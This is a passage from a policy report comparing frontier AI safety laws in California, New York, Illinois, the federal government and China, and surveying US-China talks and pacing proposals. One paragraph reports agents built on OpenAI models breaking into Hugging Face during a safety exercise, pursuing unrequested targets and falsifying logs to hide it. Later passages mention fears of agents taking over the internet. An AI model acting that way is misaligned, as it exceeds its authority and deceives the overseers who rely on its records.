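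The opening findings of California's act accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year. According to Mondaq, only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in mid-2026, and analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a Chinese developer crosses the threshold, California could still have trouble collecting a fine, because a company in Beijing may have no office or assets in the state.

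### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but asked for changes, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws use the same size thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk.

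New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing. The 72 hours start when the developer establishes that an incident has occurred or has good reason to believe so. The amended text from the New York State Senate also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts rather than the safety of its models. Large developers must also fund the new office that supervises them. That office is part of the state's financial regulator, which can write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without a new statute.

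Illinois added a requirement for outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the yearly audit must be done by an independent third party with expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report. The audits begin in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists only the annual disclosure statement and the ban on false statements about risk as duties that start in 2027.

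| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, most duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

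The three laws are similar enough that a company can meet them with one set of procedures. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and Mondaq reports that on the day the state's House passed it, the company released a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements.

### What the federal government asks for

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring safeguards from frontier developers, nor one *preempting* (overriding) state AI laws. President Trump tried to discourage state rules through a December 2025 executive order, which told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. It also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute. Commerce had not finished its evaluation when National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real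 Time* reviewed progress in 2026, and the policy framework the administration issued in March 2026 did not override any state laws.

The most developed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have required audits every six months and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation lasting a month could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that federal rules would have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

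After the Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began to rework the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Senate negotiators had their own draft in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The Senate draft would also have overridden state laws.

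Federal oversight of releases is voluntary for now, and companies that decline to take part face no penalty. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity that directed agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies. It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to a first group of trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. These partners can then find and fix flaws, much as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. The order encourages early access but doesn't require it, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing scheme, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained.

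CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, already had voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These arrangements give officials a real chance to find problems before release, but outsiders can't easily judge how good they are. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but keeping the procedure secret prevents both Chinese officials and American voters from seeing what American developers have to do.

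On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

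### The export order on Anthropic's models

In the same month that Trump disclaimed any licensing scheme, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey, describes the requirement and its effects. It applied anywhere in the world and included foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly distinguish foreign nationals from American users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. Commerce then partly relaxed the restriction by authorising release to specific trusted partners.

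The June executive order left the government's existing authority over exports untouched, because its disclaimer covered only the powers that the order itself created. The government can therefore act within days, without a new law, to stop an American developer from offering a closed model. No state law on frontier models gives officials a comparable power.

An export licence is a poor substitute for a safeguard obligation because it depends on who receives the model rather than on how safe the model is. The order applied to foreign persons, so it kept Mythos and Fable from American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality. If the company had been able to, it could have gone on selling to every American with the same safeguards as before. The order also set no public standard that a developer could meet in advance by improving its filters.

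The method also works only on closed models, because nobody can recall downloaded weights and American export rules have traditionally exempted technology that is already public. Such an order largely can't reach a Chinese developer such as Z.ai in any case.

Repeated American shutdowns could also push users, including those who defend hospitals and power grids, towards models with weaker safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to protect themselves against a sudden loss of access, partly by keeping open-weight models in reserve, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

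### What Amodei thinks American law lacks

Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined federal legislation on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles. The first would require risk assessments when a company trains a model, uses it internally or sells it. The second would make safety testing compulsory. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* adds that officials could block models they judged unsafe. The third would place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's.

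The other two principles concern speed. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. The government could also stop a company from training or deploying a model whose abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This last rule is an example of *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

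Compulsory testing with the power to block a release would make the most difference to misuse. SB 53 requires a company to report its own assessment, and the June order lets a company volunteer for a federal one. Under Amodei's proposal, someone other than the developer would test the model, and a bad result could stop its release. The waiting period is more relevant to loss of control and the speed of research than to misuse, although it could also give defenders extra time if they had access to the model during that period.

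Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

Amodei has an obvious interest in his proposals becoming law, since Anthropic already does some of what he proposes and its rivals would have to do it too. But Anthropic falls short of his standard in places. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants in law. Thezvi, who supports most of the proposals, says that outside evaluators at the leading companies have not received full employee-like access, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that requiring risk reports by law would achieve much against a company determined to get around the requirement. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman,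 thinks the plan is too weak and has proposed a ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control.

Chinese developers are regulated too, contrary to the assumption behind the usual objection that stricter American rules would let China catch up. InfoCom reports that Trump has used this argument for lighter regulation. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls on chips so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful, though whether the controls would give them that much time is a separate question.

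### How a company registers a model in China

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Sheehan is an expert on Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The central rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but exempt research and internal use. A provider must pass a security assessment and register if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators take this to include ordinary chatbots.

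The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online censorship. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the detailed requirements in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. Such standards are formally recommendations, but a company that ignored them would have little chance of registering.

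1. The company checks its training data. Staff read at least 4,000 items drawn at random, and at least 96% must be acceptable. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source.
2. The company tests the model's answers. It prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%.
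3. It tests refusals in both directions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.
4. It files an application with the CAC's office in its province. The file includes the company's own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
5. The provincial office reviews the file, tries out the model and passes the case to the national CAC, which makes the final decision.

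A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. Registration is routine, and the CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

Unlike SB 53, this procedure lets the government decide whether a finished model can be released to the public. Sheehan says it has not dramatically slowed innovation, which supports Abiri's view that regulation slows developers less than they fear. But the test mostly concerns content, and serious tests for dangerous capabilities might take developers longer.

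### What the Chinese tests look for

The 31 risks in TC260's document fall into five groups, and the document sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
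| Harm to other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The first group makes up about 35% of these 1,130 questions. It includes subversion of the state, separatism and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography, which Western developers also restrict. So somewhat less than a third of the questions are political in the narrow sense. Political questions make up a larger share of the refusal test, which covers only the first two groups.

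The 31 risks do not include helping with a cyberattack, helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A question about making a weapon could appear under terrorism, and a company can use such questions for the remaining 870 or so of its 2,000, but the document sets no minimum for them. It covers these dangers in a general passage, under which providers should watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. The passage sets no test or pass mark.

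This is consistent with GLM-5.2's weak results on biology in CAISI's tests. Those tests can't show that the Chinese rules caused the weakness, but biological safeguards do little to help a developer's model pass registration.

China's Interim Measures require companies to register the service they offer, so Z.ai must register its chatbot before the Chinese public can use it. The measures have no separate step for a company that puts a model's weights online for programmers abroad.

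### Chinese rules beyond chatbots

Chinese officials have paid more attention to dangerous capabilities since they wrote the first rules. AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and the national cyber-emergency centre released in September 2025, covers the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the possibility that people lose control of AI, and the possibility that criminals adapt open-source models. The framework is guidance, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. But TC260 also writes the standards that regulators use in registration, so the framework could shape future tests.

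An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added AI to the law for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. These are mostly tasks for the government, and the new AI article sets no capability threshold for developers. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), close to California's maximum for a single violation.

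Separate Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. An AI developer would normally have to report a major break-in, so it might have to disclose a theft of model weights sooner than it would in California. But these rules concern attacks on networks, and they do not clearly require a developer to report that its own model has become able to carry out such attacks.

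Sheehan says that regulators have recently used their registration and standards systems for labels on AI-generated content, strict rules for companion chatbots and emerging safeguards on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). The rules on agents could matter most for cyber misuse, because they could require testers to check a model's actions as well as its answers. GLM-5.2's refusals, for example, disappeared in CAISI's agent tasks.

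In November 2026 China's planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation. A new law could require developers to address the framework's concerns, but the promise doesn't settle whether the law would cover publishing model weights. That decision is hard for the Chinese government because open release has helped Chinese companies win users around the world.

### What Chinese companies have promised

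Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for safety, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their work.

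Their record is mixed. Z.ai helped write the framework for open-weight models described earlier, but it appeared in 2026, and the Seoul signatories had promised their frameworks by February 2025. Z.ai also chose to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but not for long enough to fix the model's weak safeguards. The promise of openness looks even weaker, because Chinese companies rarely publish safety results.

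Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 illustrates how little the commitments settle. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company's release notes warned that the model might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf and advised users to add explicit limits where they needed an agent to stay within bounds. The warning was candid, but it left containing the model to whoever downloads it. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their test results, described earlier, on 23 July. No Chinese rule described above would have required Moonshot to wait for those results, and SB 53 would not have required an American company in the same position to wait either.

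### The two systems compared

The Chinese system has the stronger procedure because officials examine a service before the public can use it. The American state laws focus more clearly on catastrophic harm, but they rely on developers to judge their own models. To close the gap on misuse, China would mainly need to add tests for dangerous capabilities to its existing procedure and apply that procedure to the release of model weights. The United States has more expertise in such tests but would need to make them compulsory.

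| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Large developers publish summaries of their own risk assessments in California; federal testing is voluntary | Companies test and the CAC reviews before a public service opens, mainly for content |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Each large developer sets its own; the federal cyber tests are classified | No numerical threshold in the registration standard; Framework 2.0 names the dangers but is voluntary |
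| Incident reporting | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; 72 hours in New York from 2027 | Within hours for serious cybersecurity incidents, under general rules |
| Protection of weights | Large developers must publish and follow their own security practices | General cybersecurity duties |
| Open-weight release | Allowed, with a transparency report for frontier models | Allowed; registration covers public services rather than weights |
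| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California; export licences as an emergency power | The CAC can refuse registration, and regulators can order a company to suspend a service |

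## What the two governments have agreed, and how obligations could be coordinated

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. They had not agreed on any requirements for developers, so either government could drop its own safeguard rules without breaking a promise to the other.

### From Geneva to Washington

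American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames this mismatch for stalling the talks, which drifted into politics and trade.

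Later that year, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his promise conditional on the other's. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement is a precedent for stating a common rule without a treaty, though it does not address criminals who misuse a model.

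AI returned to the agenda after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Five days after the leaders met, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent's aim is the closest either government has come to addressing misuse in these talks, but criminals and terrorists can already download most of the leading Chinese models.

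On 20 September Bessent and a team under Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

Xi visited Washington later that week. Afterwards the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the wording. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify a warning or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι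 επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and keep AI under human control at all times. In the same account, Trump proposed closer cooperation on super intelligence, farm goods and energy. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

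The Americans reported two further understandings. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier he had told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

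Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the guardrails or the military agreement.

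It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. It did if the promised exchange was the leaders' own meeting, as The Korea Times understood it. But Bessent had described something more technical. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No result of such a comparison appears in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting or in Trump's and Bessent's reported remarks afterwards. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

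None of these statements requires a developer to test a model, apply a safeguard or delay a release. They don't define an incident or set a threshold above which both countries would treat a model as dangerous. A Chinese company could publish the weights of a model that breaks into computer networks, or an American company could switch off its filters, without either government breaking a commitment to the other.

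### Five ways to coordinate

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the governments to exchange testing methods. Sheehan wants each country to improve its own safeguards without waiting for the other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, proposes that the two countries agree on red lines. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants them to negotiate limits on development. The most ambitious plan is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that preceded his legislative proposals.

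| Form | What an American developer would do differently | What a Chinese developer would do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing practice | Nothing compulsory; it could adopt better tests | Nothing compulsory; it could adopt better tests |
| Safety in parallel | Follow any stricter rules that Washington adopts | Follow any stricter rules that Beijing adopts |
| Red lines and incident alerts | Report serious incidents fast enough for Washington to warn Beijing | Report serious incidents fast enough for Beijing to warn Washington |
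| Negotiated limits | Accept modest limits on capabilities | Accept some limits on development |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Admit outside evaluators, then slow down together with other companies in democracies | Nothing until the last stage, then slow down and let others verify it |

### Exchanging test methods

In MacCarthy and Schonander's version, technical experts from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models for dangers before release and of reducing those dangers. They would start with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as faulty code that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up in return.

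Such exchanges could improve safeguards even without new laws. For example, CAISI's agent tasks exposed a weakness in GLM-5.2's refusals that tests using openly criminal requests had missed. A Chinese regulator could use the same method to find this weakness in a model before its release, but it would have to choose to run the test and act on a bad result.

MacCarthy and Schonander want both delegations to the talks to include technical experts who understand the tests and senior officials with the authority to act on them. They fear a repeat of Geneva, partly because of rumours that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership.

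The most obvious danger is that teaching a rival how to test for an ability may also teach it how to build that ability. Sheehan accepts that the two are hard to separate in some areas, and suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even an adversary to use it. Where the details are too sensitive, officials could discuss general approaches instead, which seems workable for much of the subject. An official can explain why testers should remove a model's refusals first, for instance, without handing over working exploits.

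A more serious weakness, at least for misuse, is that MacCarthy and Schonander would not press China to restrict open-weight releases. They argue that China would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies. The United States has no such restrictions either, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value". This is a good reason for Washington not to demand restrictions from Beijing, but without them the largest gap in Chinese safeguards remains. MacCarthy and Schonander instead suggest joint work on securing open models. That would help only if researchers found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues doubt this in the work described earlier.

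### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal includes similar exchanges, but he expects each government to make the most important decisions at home, strengthening its safeguards because it thinks its own security requires them, whatever the other does. To reduce misuse, Washington could require tests for dangerous capabilities, and Beijing could add them to its registration procedure. The talks would let each side learn what the other was doing. Without that information, Sheehan argues, leaders in both countries will assume that the other side has sacrificed safety for speed.

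In the earlier payoff example, credible information could sustain the arrangement only if the governments judged the harm from misuse to be greater than the value of the lead. If officials value the lead more, talks could still help by persuading them that the harm is larger than they had thought.

Sceptics can object that a government may describe excellent safeguards in a meeting and never enforce them. Sheehan answers that his approach doesn't rely on trust. He thinks a dialogue often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and worked on guardrails, which, together with an analysis of the other country's interests, helps to predict what it will do. This is useful evidence about competence but weaker evidence about enforcement, because an official can understand a danger and still let an important national company release its model. Sheehan concedes that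 the approach might prove insufficient. He also refuses to trade looser chip controls for safety measures, and would end the talks if that were all China wanted.

### Red lines and incident alerts

Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism". The two governments would agree on red lines around cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, theft of models and use by non-state actors.

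The two governments have begun to take up one part of this idea, the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo explained that each country first needs a system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments then need a threshold for passing a report to the other side, and probably technical staff to do the work.

Experts disagree about what should count as an incident. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would count both accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

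The choice of definition would affect which incidents are covered. In one recent incident, almost 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, according to Amodei. Triolo's definition could cover a similar break-in to a Chinese system, but Chan's probably wouldn't.

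The reporting laws described earlier are a poor basis for such a channel. California requires developers to report to a state office rather than the federal government, and usually gives them 15 days. A developer could therefore comply and still leave the US government unable to warn China for two weeks. China's deadline is much shorter, but it doesn't clearly apply when a company's own model becomes dangerous.

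Governments may also hesitate to share reports that reveal their own weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but that its survival depends on how well both sides protect sensitive information. MacCarthy and Schonander object that red lines require more trust than the countries have, so they should come only after a long period of exchanges. The September agreement shows that the governments were ready to accept an alert channel sooner than their argument implied, but not that they are ready for red lines.

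Even a good channel would do little to prevent the first attack with an open-weight model, because copies of the model cannot be recalled. An alert could still give the other country's defenders time to repair a flaw before a second attack.

### Negotiated limits

McGuire has written that the talks should aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Neither government could then relax the limits on its developers without breaking a commitment to the other. This would address the prisoner's dilemma directly, because each country would give up any advantage from weaker safeguards in return for the other doing the same. The agreements would need common thresholds and a way to check compliance.

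McGuire doesn't expect such an agreement soon. After the September summit, he said its limited results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that might keep it behind.

The terms also seem to favor the United States. McGuire wants stricter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and Chinese developers would also have to accept limits under a safety agreement. He answers that the two policies can be pursued separately, and that even tougher chip controls wouldn't rule out cooperation on safety. That is plausible for an exchange of test methods, which would require little of China. It is less plausible for limits on development, because both policies would then restrict Chinese AI development.

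Another worry is that China is using the talks to gain time. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, as saying that this year's summits served Xi's goal of "dragging things out" while continuing to talk. But the published outcomes don't show China rejecting an American proposal for binding limits, so the slow progress could equally reflect a lack of ambition in Washington.

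### Amodei's three stages of pacing

Amodei thought that pacing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI has sped up its own development since about the summer of 2026 by helping to build the next models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. These concerns are mainly about loss of control, but slower progress would also delay when a model first becomes useful to criminals.

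In the first stage, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies. He compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In the second stage, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In the third stage, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's, and would have to verify compliance. Amodei says the stages need not happen in strict order.

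The American lead over China limits how much time the second stage can add for safety work. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to two-thirds of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. After 18 months, the Americans have made 12 months' worth of progress and the Chinese 18, so the lead has gone. The Americans have gained six months for safety work, the same length as their original lead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute put the delay before open models match closed ones on cyber skills at only four to seven months. If the overall lead is similar, the second stage can't provide the time he wants unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

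The example is too pessimistic if Chinese developers depend on copying American advances, because slower American progress would slow them too. It is too optimistic if Americans refuse to use up their whole lead.

Amodei proposes enlarging the American lead through tighter chip controls and action against distillation, the training of Chinese models on American models' outputs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, doubts that this would ever produce a slowdown. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans have kept describing China as about to catch up. If fear determines how large a lead people want, a larger lead may not satisfy them.

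A government could answer Qian's objection by announcing in advance how large a lead it would need before it began to slow its developers. Amodei instead asks for a lead "as large as possible", which makes sense as a negotiating position but doesn't specify when anyone should stop racing.

Some proposals would begin work on the third stage without waiting for a larger lead. IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and prepare verification methods. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns. Officials could pursue both proposals in the existing talks, although they would have to take up a subject that neither president has endorsed.

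### How China responded to pacing

China's foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script". State media read the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies with export controls and use the resulting lead to design a global safety system without China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. The experts called instead for more coordination between major economies and for open, inclusive governance.

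These reactions concerned the American lead more than the idea of slowing down. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that much of China's technology and policy community was sceptical of pacing but did not reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that the plan could work. In private conversations, some influential policy specialists said they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in pacing as one response. Conversations with a few people can't show what the leadership would accept, but they suggest that a proposal without the language about defeating an authoritarian rival would be better received.

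The two sides also disagree about timing. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and see slower progress, so they think rapid AI self-improvement is still far away. Policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about political unrest, fake images of leaders and emotional dependence on chatbots. They would see slowing down to prevent a distant danger as a large sacrifice, especially while Chinese companies are trying to catch up. Chan sees more room for cooperation on cyberattacks and systems that escape control, which worry both countries.

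Some Chinese policy has moved in that direction. A few days after the essay, China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework. It adds risks from autonomous agents, cyber threats from stronger models and the possibility of a system improving itself, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, which summarises Guardian reporting. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI in Beijing, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China would not slow down on American companies' terms, because it regards AI as a core capability of a sovereign state.

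### Washington's position

Trump has refused to slow down as well. ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026) reports that during Xi's September visit, Trump wrote that AI should be left as it was, while Xi wanted it to remain under human control and benefit people. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, as VOA reported, although he said in Shenzhen that the technology needed watching. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge over China.

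It is therefore unclear what the joint guardrails Trump announced on his return would cover. They could include military decisions and incident alerts without contradicting his other statements, but they could hardly include a common slowdown. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent's remarks support that reading. He said American AI companies' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A new American rule that further restricted China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

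## Which American chips Chinese companies may buy or rent

In early December 2026, a Chinese company needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to import NVIDIA's H200, and NVIDIA had stopped shipping it. The American government had refused to allow sales of the faster Blackwell and Rubin chips. Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries, but an American rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit had begun to restrict these rentals.

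### How a chip comes under control

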